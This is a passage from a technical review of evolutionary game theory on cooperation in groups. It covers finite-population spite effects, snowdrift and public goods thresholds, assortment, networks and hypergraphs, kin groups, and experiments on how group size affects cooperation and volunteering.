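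f_C − f_D = [(Z−N)/(Z−1)] × (average of B(h+1) − B(h)) − (a cooperator's average cost),

where h is the number of cooperators among N−1 individuals drawn from the Z−2 who are not being compared. In the linear public goods game, each contribution adds rc/N, and the formula gives the finite-population threshold for r derived earlier.

If the group is the whole population, the first term is zero and cooperators earn less than defectors by the amount they contribute. In the snowdrift game with N = Z, everybody gets b as long as anyone shovels, and each of the k cooperators contributes c/k. Defectors therefore earn more for every k from 1 to Z−1. Even the last cooperator eventually copies the defectors because they earn more, after which everybody earns nothing.

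This result depends on imitation. A player who compared the payoffs of its own two options, instead of its payoff with someone else's, would still shovel if nobody else did. The game's Nash equilibria are the same whether the N players are the whole population or a small part of it.

Souza and colleagues apply the effect to Amish communities that build a church together, an example from the 1985 film *Witness*. Everybody is called on to help and everybody benefits, so their model predicts cooperation will fail. They suggest that this may be why such communities often enforce participation. Another possibility is that people who want a church don't decide whether to help based on whether they will end up worse off than their neighbours.

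### Thresholds in a population of 50

Souza and colleagues studied the finite population mainly with a threshold M, the number of cooperators a job needs. With 50 players in groups of 20 and thresholds from 1 to 20, selection pushed the population in much the same directions as in an infinite population. They then set both M and b/c to 5 and compared groups of 10, 20 and 40. In larger groups, cooperators had the advantage over a narrower range of frequencies.

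The formula above gives the exact ranges for these settings. The last column gives the corresponding range in a very large population.

| Group size N | Cooperators ahead, Z = 50 | As a share of 50 | Very large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 to 36 | 22% to 72% | 17% to 78% |
| 20 | 6 to 18 | 12% to 36% | 8% to 44% |
| 40 | 5 to 7 | 10% to 14% | 4% to 24% |

Much of the narrowing would happen even without the spite effect, because in larger groups a smaller share of cooperators is enough to supply five, and beyond that share more are rarely needed. The spite effect removes about a fifth of the remaining range in groups of 10 and most of it in groups of 40.

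Souza and colleagues conclude that when the group is nearly as large as the population, cooperators are at a disadvantage whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. Strictly, this is true only if the group is the whole population. Suppose groups of 49 form in a population of 50 and exactly five players cooperate. A cooperator's group fails if the one player left out is another cooperator, which has probability 4/49. A defector's group fails with probability 5/49. Cooperators therefore do better if b/49 exceeds c/5, which means b/c is above 9.8.

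### Is stable cooperation an artefact?

Molina and Earn (2019) raise a broader objection in a bioRxiv preprint, *Instability of cooperation in finite populations*. They find many cases in which a snowdrift game has a stable cooperative strategy in an infinite population but none in a finite one, "no matter how large". In those finite populations, contributing nothing evolves from any starting point. They conclude that the apparent evolution of cooperation in such games is an artefact of the infinite-population approximation. The published version is *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability of cooperation* (Molina and Earn, 2024).

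Their model differs from the one used so far, because players choose how much to contribute. A player who contributes x in a group whose contributions total τ earns B(τ) − C(x). Each player bears the cost of its own contribution, so nobody's help makes the work cheaper for others. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, give the condition for a contribution X at which selection favours neither slightly more nor slightly less. In the present notation it is

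[(Z−N)/(Z−1)] × B′(NX) = C′(X),

where B′ and C′ are the marginal benefit and marginal cost. The factor on the left is the chance that a competitor is outside the group.

According to the 2019 analysis, the infinite-population prediction fails when the group exceeds a critical proportion of the population, and this proportion itself depends on population size. For games in which the marginal benefit falls and the marginal cost does not, the 2021 condition is enough to calculate it. Let ρ = C′(0)/B′(0) be the ratio of marginal cost to marginal benefit when nobody contributes. A positive X satisfies the condition only if (Z−N)/(Z−1) is above ρ, so the critical proportion is

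N/Z = 1 − ρ(1 − 1/Z).

For example, suppose the benefit B(τ) is 4τ − τ² up to a total of τ = 2 and 4 beyond that, and the cost C(x) is 2x. Then ρ is 1/2. In an infinite population, a group's total contribution settles at 1. In a population of 50, it settles at 0.78 in groups of 10 and 0.37 in groups of 20. The critical proportion is 51%, so in groups of 26 or more, nobody ends up contributing.

The all-or-nothing snowdrift game has the same critical proportion, with γ in place of ρ. The objection therefore applies even when players cannot vary their contributions. It also applies to populations of any size if groups grow in proportion. At γ = 0.5, cooperators cannot invade when groups contain 60% of the population, whether the population is 50 or five million.

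If group size stays fixed, however, the problem disappears as the population grows. In the example above, groups of 20 in a population of 1,000 contribute 0.98, almost the infinite-population total. Most situations these models describe, such as drivers on a road or casual groups in a city, involve small groups drawn from large populations. The objection is serious for jobs that involve most of a small, closed community whose members copy only one another.

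### How long a mixture lasts

If players only copy each other, chance will eventually end even a mixture that selection maintains. Every finite population ends up with only cooperators or only defectors, as Souza and colleagues point out, though this can take an extremely long time. The population then never changes again, because nobody is left who plays the other strategy.

To leave the mixture, the population has to take many steps against selection. Under the Fermi rule with average payoffs, the odds against each step are e^(β|f_C − f_D|). Multiplying the odds of these steps gives e^(βZA), where A is the area between the graph of f_C − f_D and zero, from x* to one end of the range. In a large population, the smaller of the two areas determines how long the mixture lasts. With b = 4 and c = 2, the areas are as follows.

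| Group size N | Area towards all defecting | Area towards all cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

At β = 1, ten additional players therefore multiply the expected duration by about 5 in pairs and by about 9 in groups of five. By comparison, Gokhale and Traulsen report that in a Moran process without selection, a strategy that spreads from one individual to the whole population takes Z(Z−1) steps on average to do so. This is 2,450 steps in a population of 50 and only about four times as many in a population of 100.

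The table also shows that pairs most likely end with everybody cooperating, and groups of five with everybody defecting. The difference between the areas is the average of the gains from switching, d_j. In the snowdrift game these gains add up to b − cH_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is the N-th harmonic number. A large population is therefore likely to end in full cooperation if γ is below 1/H_N. At γ = 0.5, this holds for groups of two or three but not for larger ones.

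*Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) examines a two-player snowdrift game in which some players, the zealots, always cooperate. When selection is stronger than a critical value, the time until everybody cooperates grows roughly exponentially with the population size Z. Under weaker selection, it grows only as Z ln Z. The critical value falls to zero as the number of zealots falls to zero, which fits the exponential times above.

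Real populations also have newcomers and people who try something different. After cooperators have died out, a single new cooperator can start the mixture again if γ is below (Z−N)/(Z−1). Over periods much shorter than the time to extinction, the mixture describes the population better than the end state does.

### Can one cooperator take over?

A strategy reaches fixation when it takes over the whole population. If payoffs made no difference, a single cooperator's strategy would reach fixation with probability 1/Z, because each of the Z individuals' strategies would be equally likely to spread to everyone. Selection favours the fixation of cooperation if the probability is higher than 1/Z.

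Under the Fermi rule with average payoffs and a small β, the probability is approximately

1/Z + (β/Z²) × Σ (Z−k)[f_C(k) − f_D(k)],

where k runs from 1 to Z−1. The weights Z−k are largest when cooperators are rare, because a population that starts with one cooperator passes through small numbers more often than large ones. In a very large population, averaging over group compositions turns these weights into N−j, and selection favours the fixation of cooperation if

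Σ (N−j) d_j > 0,

with j running from 0 to N−1. Kurokawa and Ihara published this rule in 2009. Gokhale and Traulsen did so in 2010, and their review notes that it holds for a wide class of evolutionary processes.

In the snowdrift game, the first gain contributes N(b − c). The others contribute −c(N−j)/(j + 1) each, which add up to −c[(N+1)(H_N − 1) − (N−1)]. The total is Nb − c[(N+1)H_N − N], so the condition becomes

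b/c > (N+1)H_N/N − 1.

For pairs this is 1.25, which corresponds to γ = 0.8 and an equilibrium share of cooperators of exactly 1/3. This result is an instance of the one-third rule for two-player games. Gokhale and Traulsen state the rule for games with an unstable mixture, where selection favours fixation if the mixture lies below 1/3. The mixture in the snowdrift game is stable, so it has to lie above 1/3 for selection to favour fixation.

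The sum over k can also be worked out exactly for a finite population, with the payoffs derived above. It gives

b/c > [1 + (N+1)(H_N − 1)Z/(Z−N)]/N.

The table compares the values of b/c that a single cooperator needs in order to invade and for selection to favour its fixation.

| Group size N | Invasion, Z = 50 | Fixation, Z = 50 | Fixation, very large Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
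| 5 | 1.09 | 1.91 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 2.75 | 2.22 |
| 20 | 1.63 | 4.60 | 2.78 |
| 40 | 4.90 | 16.83 | 3.39 |

With b/c = 2 and groups of ten, rare cooperators spread, but a single cooperator is less likely to take over the population than if payoffs made no difference, because selection works against cooperators once they are common.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), call a strategy evolutionarily stable in a finite population if selection opposes both the invasion and the fixation of a single mutant. In the ordinary snowdrift game, defection meets both conditions whenever γ is above (Z−N)/(Z−1), because cooperators then earn less than defectors at every frequency.

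With a threshold, the tests can disagree. In a group of three that needs two cooperators, the weighted sum in units of b is

3(−γ/2) + 2(1 − γ/2) − γ/3 = 2 − 17γ/6,

which is positive if γ is below 0.71. At γ = 0.5, rare cooperators lose out in a large population, yet under weak selection a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. Defection is evolutionarily stable by the infinite-population definition but not by the finite one.

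Molina and Earn (2021) show that this can happen even if mutants contribute almost the same amount as residents. In one example, a population of 200 plays in groups of five, the benefit is the square of the total contribution, and each resident contributes 0.2571. Mutants with slightly different contributions earn less than residents while rare, but simulations confirmed that selection favours their fixation. Because the benefit accelerates, mutants do better relative to residents as their number grows.

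The condition that determines the value 0.2571 also implies that selection favours larger contributions if residents give more than this, and smaller ones if they give less. A population changing in small steps would therefore move away from this point and would be unlikely to reach it, which is a weakness of the example. A similar problem can arise at a contribution that small steps do lead to, but only if the marginal cost rises between N and 2N−1 times as fast as the marginal benefit.

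Molina and Earn also show that a stable contribution in an infinite population has a stable counterpart in every sufficiently large finite one, provided that group size is fixed and the marginal benefit falls while the marginal cost does not. This holds for any process in which the type with the higher average payoff is expected to increase. How large the population has to be depends on the game and the process.

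*Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) studies players who, instead of imitating others, look only at their own payoff and are more likely to switch if it falls short of their aspiration. It finds that this rule is less likely than imitation to favour cooperation in the snowdrift game. Under weak selection, such players switch almost at random, so about half of them cooperate at any time. Selection then favours cooperation only if cooperators earn more than defectors at x = 1/2, which requires b/c to be above (2ᴺ − 1)/N, or 6.2 in groups of five and 102 in groups of ten. Under imitation with very rare random switching in a large population, b/c only has to be above H_N, which is 2.3 in groups of five and 2.9 in groups of ten.

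Aspiration removes the spite effect when selection is weak. Each player's strategy is then nearly independent of the others', so cooperators and defectors have the same number of cooperating co-players on average, even if the group is the whole population.

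## When co-players are not a random draw

The results so far assume that a player's co-players are a random sample of everybody else. But relatives often hunt together and neighbours clear the same road, which changes how many cooperators a cooperator meets. The outcome also depends on whether players compete with their own co-players.

### How much assortment the linear game needs

Assortment, F, is the probability that a given co-player of a cooperator cooperates, minus the probability that a given co-player of a defector cooperates. If a share x of the population cooperates, these probabilities are x + (1 − x)F for a cooperator and x(1 − F) for a defector. F is zero under binomial sampling.

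A player has N−1 co-players, so a cooperator expects (N−1)F more cooperating co-players than a defector does. In the linear public goods game, each of them is worth rc/N. Adding this to the gain from switching, rc/N − c, gives

f_C − f_D = (rc/N)[1 + (N−1)F] − c.

Cooperators therefore earn more if

r[1 + (N−1)F]/N > 1.

Sampling without replacement is a special case. A cooperator then has, on average, (N−1)/(Z−1) fewer cooperating co-players than a defector, so F = −1/(Z−1), and the condition becomes the finite-population threshold r > N(Z−1)/(Z−N). In *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020) obtain the same threshold for a population in which every possible group plays.

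A fairly small positive F can make a large difference. In groups of five with r = 3, cooperators die out under binomial sampling, which favours them only if r exceeds 5. With assortment, they are favoured if 3(1 + 4F)/5 > 1, or F > 1/6. At that threshold, if half the population cooperates, a cooperator's co-players cooperate about 58% of the time and a defector's about 42%. As group size increases, the required F rises towards a limit of 1/r, which is 1/3 in this example.

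If contributors get nothing back and their co-players share a benefit b, the condition is bF > c. This is Hamilton's rule from the theory of kin selection, with F as the relatedness between group members.

### Rivals who play each other

The assortment condition assumes that players compete with the whole population. If the two players who compare payoffs also play each other, the two-player snowdrift mixture has fewer cooperators, as Hauert and Miękisz found. To see how many fewer, suppose each player has n partners, one of whom is its rival. When a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, the cooperator got b − c from their game and the defector got b. Their other n−1 partners are random, so the two have the same expected total when

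−c + (n−1)[b − c − x(b − c/2)] = 0.

Hauert and Miękisz measure cost by σ = c/(2b − c), which is a cooperator's share of the work, c/2, divided by its net payoff when both players cooperate. (They write r for this ratio.) The stable share of cooperators is 1 − σ if rivals do not play each other, and

x* = 1 − σ(n+1)/(n−1)

if they do. With four partners, cooperators disappear once σ reaches 3/5, which corresponds to γ = 0.75. Under random sampling they would survive up to γ = 1.

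In general, the limit is γ = 1 − 1/n. A lone cooperator earns n(b − c) from its games, and a defector who plays against it earns b, so the cooperator earns more only if n(b − c) > b. The same limit applies to the N-player snowdrift game if each player belongs to n groups and shares exactly one of them with its rival. If rivals have played only one game, with each other, cooperators cannot survive, however small the cost of cooperating.

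In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator's average disadvantage per game rises from c to c + b/n, so cooperators die out faster. This is the formula for the spite effect with n in place of Z − 1. In both cases a cooperator helps its competitor, but here this happens in a population of any size.

### Does living among neighbours help?

On a lattice, each player plays with and copies fixed neighbours. Clusters of cooperators can form, which raises F. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reviews a 2004 study in which Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice can reduce cooperation in the two-player snowdrift game, although researchers had long thought that clustering helped cooperation. Hauert and Doebeli explained that the game's payoffs make it harder for clusters to form and grow, since a player next to a cooperator does best to defect.

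Hauert and Miękisz argue that whether a lattice appears to help cooperation depends on the mixture it is compared with. In their simulations of a 100 × 100 lattice with four neighbours per player, cooperators were rarer at high costs than in the usual mixture, 1 − σ. But lattice players compare payoffs with their own partners, and 1 − σ applies to players who do not. The lattice had more cooperators at every cost than the mixture for players who do.

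Both comparisons are valid. The usual mixture is the right baseline for testing whether a mixed population would cooperate less after settling into fixed neighbourhoods, because settling changes partners and rivals together. The adjusted mixture isolates the effect of clustering, which is positive.

The way players replace or copy each other also determines how often partners compete. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours, who are often not neighbours of each other, compete for the empty place. Birth-death updating works like the Moran process, except that the offspring replaces a neighbour, so partners compete directly. With weak selection and n neighbours per player, cooperators in the two-player prisoner's dilemma can succeed under death-birth updating if b > nc, but never under birth-death updating. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics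 of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, find the same distinction in group games. Players who copy by comparing themselves with a neighbour compete with their direct neighbours, while players under death-birth updating compete with their neighbours' neighbours.

### The snowdrift game on a network

In *Collective Evolutionary Dynamics and Spatial Reciprocity under the N-Person Snowdrift Game*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2012) simulated 1,000 players on a regular network with four neighbours each. Every player took part in five five-player games, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Players then compared their total payoffs with a neighbour's under the Fermi rule.

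The network increased cooperation relative to random groups when γ was below about 0.3 and reduced it at higher γ, where most runs ended with everybody defecting. At γ = 0.15, the random-group mixture has 51% cooperators, but the population on the network moved toward full cooperation whether it started with 1% or 70% cooperators. From 70%, the share of cooperators first fell as isolated cooperators disappeared, then rose as the remaining clusters grew.

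Neighbours in this model are also rivals, and they share at least two of their five games. A lone cooperator earns 5(b − c) and each of its neighbours earns at least 2b, so it cannot earn more than they do if γ is above 0.6. Cooperation failed at values of γ well below that. Santos and colleagues attribute the failure to defectors, who also form clusters, and do so more effectively as the cost rises.

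A network can also sustain cooperation at costs that would rule it out in random groups. In Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, players stand in a large ring and each plays one three-player game with its two neighbours. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, what matters is the border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors:

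- If the cooperator at the border dies, the cooperator behind it, with b − c/3, competes with the defector at the border, with b. The cooperator is behind by c/3.
- If the defector at the border dies, the cooperator at the border, with b − c/2, competes with a defector who has only defecting co-players and earns nothing. The cooperator is ahead by b − c/2.

The two cases are equally likely, so the block of cooperators tends to grow if b − c/2 exceeds c/3, which happens when γ is below 1.2. In a large population with random groups of three, selection favours cooperation by the same criterion only if γ is below 6/11, or about 0.55.

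This advantage does not hold for every network and game. Peña and colleagues found that random regular networks helped cooperation about as much as their approximation predicted, but rings and lattices with many closed loops helped less. In the volunteer's dilemma without cost sharing, cooperation required a higher b/c on rings and lattices with six or more neighbours per player than in a well-mixed population.

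### Groups as links

A hypergraph represents each group as a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of players. In an ordinary network, a link joins only two players, so a modeller has to construct larger groups from pairs. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* analyses regular hypergraphs, in which every player belongs to g groups of N players, under death-birth updating and weak selection.

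Co-players there do not follow the binomial distribution. In each group, a cooperator has on average 1/(g−1) more cooperating co-players than a defector, so

F = 1/[(N−1)(g−1)].

Suppose that a cooperator loses c in each of its g groups and gives b to each co-player. Across the g−1 groups other than the one in which it competes, it has one more cooperating co-player in total than a defector has. This adds b to its payoff, but cooperating in all g groups subtracts gc, so cooperation succeeds if b/c > g.

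In the linear public goods game, the net cost c − rc/N takes the place of c, and rc/N takes the place of b. Cooperation therefore succeeds if

r > Ng/(g+1).

This threshold is always below N. If each player belongs to two groups of three, r must exceed 2 instead of 3. As the number of groups per player grows, the threshold approaches N, because each co-player makes up a smaller share of those a player interacts with.

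With two groups of five per player, F is 1/4, well above the 1/6 that the assortment condition requires at r = 3. Yet cooperation fails at r = 3 because the threshold is r = 3.33. The assortment condition underestimates this threshold because competition is local.

*A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on whom players consider copying. A player looks at several others and copies one, favoring those with higher payoffs. When each player belongs to two groups of five, the paper's formula gives the following thresholds.

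| Players considered for copying | Multiplication factor needed |
|---|---|
| several members of one group | 5 |
| all members of both groups | 3.33 |
| one member of each group | 2.78 |

In the first row, the candidates have all just played each other, and the hypergraph gives no advantage over random groups. The middle row is the death-birth rule, and its value agrees with the hyperedge approximation. In the last row, the candidates come from different groups, so a cooperator is less likely to have helped its rival. Lin and colleagues prove that drawing candidates from more groups makes cooperation easier in every social dilemma they define. In the snowdrift game, the hypergraphs they examined hindered cooperation when the candidates came mostly from one group, but could help it when the candidates came from different groups.

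The hyperedge paper also covers nonlinear games in which each additional cooperator adds w times as much as the one before. For groups of three, the next table gives the value of r at which a single cooperator becomes more likely to take over than it would be if payoffs had no effect.

| w | Random groups, very large population | Two groups per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.44 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
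| 1.2 | 2.63 | 1.68 |

The hypergraph lowers the threshold in all three cases. However, these values concern only which strategy is likely to take over by chance under weak selection, not where a mixture of cooperators and defectors would settle.

Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) studied mixtures of group sizes in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*. They simulated 2,400 players who belonged on average to six pairs and two groups of three, with diminishing returns in pairs and increasing returns in the larger groups. When everybody belonged to the same number of groups, the results stayed close to the binomial prediction. They attribute this to their copying rule, in which players compare themselves with one member of one of their groups, and warn against concluding that regular hypergraphs always behave like random groups.

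The binomial prediction failed when a few players, the hubs, belonged to very many groups. A hub's strategy spreads to those around it, so co-players' strategies become correlated. Cooperation then took hold at a lower r. When 5% of players cooperated at the start, full cooperation required a lower r if those players were hubs than if they were the players with the fewest groups. Burgio and colleagues found a similar advantage in the linear game. On networks with hubs, cooperators began to survive at 78% of the random-group threshold when all games were between pairs, and at 60% when players who were all linked to one another played in threes. Without hubs, the threshold hardly changed.

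### Groups of relatives

Relatives often play the same strategy, so groups that form around families have a positive F. F is all that matters in the linear game, but the outcome of a nonlinear game also depends on how many relatives end up in the same group.

In a snowdrift game among cooperators and a few defectors, cooperators earn b − c/N, and a defector earns b unless all its co-players also defect, in which case it earns nothing. If a share F of groups are families whose members all play the same strategy, and the other groups form at random, a rare defector is in a group of defectors with probability F. Full cooperation is therefore stable if bF > c/N, or F > γ/N. At γ = 0.5 in groups of five, F must exceed 0.1.

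Families can also mix within groups. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) describes one process in which this happens, where each member of a growing group attracts relatives and strangers join at a fixed rate. A rare defector's group then contains only defectors if all five members come from one family, which happens only 0.14% of the time at F = 0.1. Full cooperation becomes stable only when F reaches 0.39.

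Kristensen and colleagues use such models to explain how cooperation could start in threshold games, where a lone cooperator always loses. In one of their examples, eight people can hunt together, and the hunt needs at least five hunters to succeed. A hunter gets 2 if the hunt succeeds and −1 if it fails, while a person who stays out gets 3 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In random groups, hunters earn less on average than those who stay out, however common hunters are, so cooperation dies out.

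The simpler assumption that some groups are whole families shows how relatives change this. A rare hunter gets 2 in a family group and −1 in any other, so hunters can spread from very small numbers if more than a third of groups are families. Once hunters are common, they can persist until the share of family groups falls below about 6%. They then disappear, and can spread again from small numbers only if the share rises back above a third.

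In another of the paper's examples, the hunt needs only four people and a failed hunter loses 0.5. Hunters can then persist at 47% of the population without any family groups, if they start above 30%. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that human cooperation arose among relatives and survived in this way as people began to work with strangers. This could not happen in a linear game, where cooperators die out as soon as F falls below the required value.

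The three ways of forming groups in the model gave qualitatively similar results. Cooperation was easiest when one leader recruited everybody, a process based on foraging bands of the Nambikwara people in Brazil. The model's main weakness is that offspring compete with the whole population. If relatives group together only because nobody moves far, they also compete with each other, which can cancel the benefit of helping each other.

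### Which results depend on random groups

A defector still earns more than a cooperator in the same group, since this depends only on the payoff rules. The linear game also still has a single threshold on regular hypergraphs under weak selection, but the threshold can be well below N.

Predictions based on the gains from switching are less reliable. In Peña and colleagues' ring, selection favours cooperation in the linear game if r is above 1.5. When r is between 1.5 and 3, every gain from switching is negative, so defection is dominant and cooperators would die out in randomly drawn groups.

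For the snowdrift game, random sampling predicts that rare cooperators spread whenever c is below b, and that the population settles at one stable mixture. Both predictions can fail when co-players are not drawn at random. Cooperators can die out even when c is below b if rivals play each other, and a network or family groups can lead to full cooperation. The mixture is more robust if players do not copy each other. In Schlager, Clauß and Kuehn (2021), *Stability analysis of multiplayer games on adaptive simplicial complexes*, players choose the best response to their current co-players and replace some of their links with links to cooperators. Cooperators and defectors coexisted over a wide range of conditions, including when groups of three played alongside pairs.

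## What experiments with groups have found

In the models, players copy others who earn more until the population settles. Most experiments with people leave out this copying and record what participants do when they face the payoffs, often only once. These experiments test whether people cooperate at the equilibrium rate, but provide little evidence about how a population would reach that rate.

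### How a laboratory imitates a random group

The simplest design is an anonymous one-shot game. Participants read the payoff rules, learn how large their group is, and choose once whether to cooperate. The experimenter forms the groups at random and pays everyone according to the result. Nobody can build a reputation or return a favour, which matches the random draw in the models. But participants never see what cooperators and defectors earned, so they cannot learn from those payoffs.

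Random re-matching lets participants learn by playing many rounds, with new groups drawn from the same pool before each round. The draw is without replacement, and laboratory pools are usually small. If 12 people play in groups of six, any two of them meet in about 45% of rounds on average (5/11). A player who defects may prompt others to defect, and those defections may soon affect that player. Someone who foresees this has a reason to cooperate that does not exist in a one-shot game.

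Many experiments keep the same groups together for several rounds. Participants can then respond directly to what their co-players did, so these experiments test the payoff rules but not random grouping.

### Public goods in groups of up to 100

In the linear public goods game with r below N, theory predicts that nobody contributes, whatever the group size. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested this prediction in 87 experiments with 1,908 participants, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, participants divided tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned its owner one cent, while a token in the group account earned every group member a fraction of a cent, usually 0.30 or 0.75. Economists call this fraction the marginal per capita return, and it equals r/N in this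 report's notation.

According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.30. Group size made no significant difference when the return was 0.75.

Contributing a token at a return of 0.30 costs a participant 0.7 cents in a group of any size. However, keeping r/N fixed raises r from 1.2 in groups of 4 to 30 in groups of 100. The larger groups therefore had much more to gain from cooperation. If everybody contributes everything, each participant earns 30 cents per token in a group of 100, compared with 1.2 cents in a group of 4.

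The experiments with 100 people required compromises. Groups stayed together for all ten rounds, most rounds lasted several days, and participants in 77 of the 87 experiments earned course credit instead of cash. A later internet experiment recruited 1,110 people from the general population for groups of 10, 40 and 100. *Data for: Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* reports that a tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by 10%, and that the effect emerged with repetition.

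Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, compared two payoff rules in games played only once. They recruited Americans online and excluded anyone who failed questions about the rules. In the public goods game, participants could contribute up to 10 cents, and every member of the group received half of the total. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gave up 10 cents and the co-players shared 30 cents, so this was an others-only game. The table shows how much a player lost by cooperating fully and how much the co-players gained.

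| Game | Group size | Participants | Cost to the cooperator | Total gain to co-players | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 62 | 5 cents | 15 cents | 39% of the money |
| Public goods | 40 | 66 | 5 cents | 195 cents | 69% of the money |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 75 | 10 cents | 30 cents | 41% of players |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 78 | 10 cents | 30 cents | 26% of players |

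Larger groups cooperated more in the public goods game and less in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, one contribution produces more total benefit in a larger group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total benefit to others stays at 30 cents and is split among more people, so each of ten co-players gets 3 cents. In both games, a player loses money by switching to cooperation, and the loss does not depend on group size, so the standard prediction is zero cooperation in all four rows.

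The evidence for the decline (p = 0.04) is weaker than the evidence for the increase (p = 0.0002). It also comes from comparing pairs with groups of eleven, and pairs may be a special case. Barcelo and Capraro cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five did not differ significantly.

*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) reports a follow-up experiment in which the public good was capped. Each of the first ten cooperators added 5 cents to everybody's payoff, and any others added nothing. Cooperating cost 10 cents and returned at most 5 cents to the cooperator, so defection was still dominant. The experiment had 1,195 participants, about 100 for each of twelve group sizes from 3 to 100.

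Cooperation was highest in groups of 15. The fitted lines rise by about 23 percentage points from groups of 3 to groups of 15, then fall by about 15 points from there to groups of 100. A peak somewhat above ten makes sense, because some members of a group of 15 will defect and the others' contributions may still count. The statistical support for the peak is less solid than these figures suggest, because a single smooth curve showed no significant effect. Capraro and Barcelo therefore fitted two straight lines that met at 15, a point they chose because cooperation peaked there.

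### Does anybody volunteer?

Research on volunteering in groups began with studies of emergencies. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes how John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a seizure in 1968 and found that people were less likely to report it when they thought more bystanders were present. Each group had only one real participant, so the experiment could not measure how often a whole group would fail to act.

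The volunteer's dilemma model predicts that as groups grow, each player volunteers less often and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. Diekmann tested his model in 1986, and Franzen extended the test in 1995 to 203 people in groups of 2 to 101. Franzen's participants volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts, and the rate did not fall steadily with group size. *Let George Do It* describes the money in both experiments as hypothetical, but Kopányi-Peuker reports that Franzen paid participants afterwards.

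Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, paid participants to play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But the proportion of groups without a volunteer fell as group size increased, contrary to the prediction that it would rise.

They explain this with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. A player volunteers with probability

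1/(1 + e^(−λ × expected gain from volunteering)),

where λ measures how precisely players respond to payoffs. This has the same form as the Fermi rule for imitation, but the player compares its own two options instead of comparing itself with somebody else. The expected gain depends on how often the co-players volunteer, and they make mistakes at the same rate.

In the experiment, a player received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, so the cost ratio was 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* reanalyses the data and estimates λ at about 11.1, almost the same as the original estimate. The next table compares the volunteering rates in the ordinary equilibrium with the fitted rates, and gives the failure rates that follow from each.

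| Group size | Volunteers, equilibrium | Volunteers, fitted model | Failures, equilibrium | Failures, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Mistakes move the volunteering rate towards 50%. In groups of 12, they raise each member's chance of volunteering by only 8 percentage points, but across all twelve members this cuts the failure rate by two thirds. With λ = 11.1, each player volunteers at least 10% of the time, whatever the group size, because volunteering by mistake never costs more than 0.2. As groups grow very large, the failure rate therefore falls to zero, whereas in the ordinary equilibrium it approaches 25%.

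Participants also varied more than this model predicts. Goeree and colleagues therefore considered versions in which some people enjoy volunteering or dislike duplicating someone else's effort. Individual differences alone would not change how often random groups of a given size fail, because that depends only on the average volunteering rate.

Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups in an experiment that connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each of the 648 participants made a single choice. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros.

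| Group size | Cost 5 euros: observed | Cost 5 euros: predicted | Cost 8 euros: observed | Cost 8 euros: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| about 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The equilibrium accurately predicted the rate of volunteering in groups of three at the lower cost. In larger groups, the rate levelled off instead of falling towards zero. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, although the equilibrium predicts that about half of them would have none at the lower cost and four fifths at the higher one. Participants in groups of 15 earned about 9 euros on average at either cost, compared with equilibrium predictions of 5 euros at the lower cost and 2 euros at the higher one. Only one group of 39 and one of about 100 played at each cost, but each group's volunteering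 rate is based on dozens of independent choices.

### The snowdrift game in the laboratory

The best-known comparison of the snowdrift game with the prisoner's dilemma studied pairs of players. *'Snowdrift' game tops 'Prisoner's Dilemma' in explaining cooperation* reports that Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues (2007) had 96 people play both games 12 times with an anonymous partner. Participants cooperated 48% of the time in the snowdrift game and 29% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

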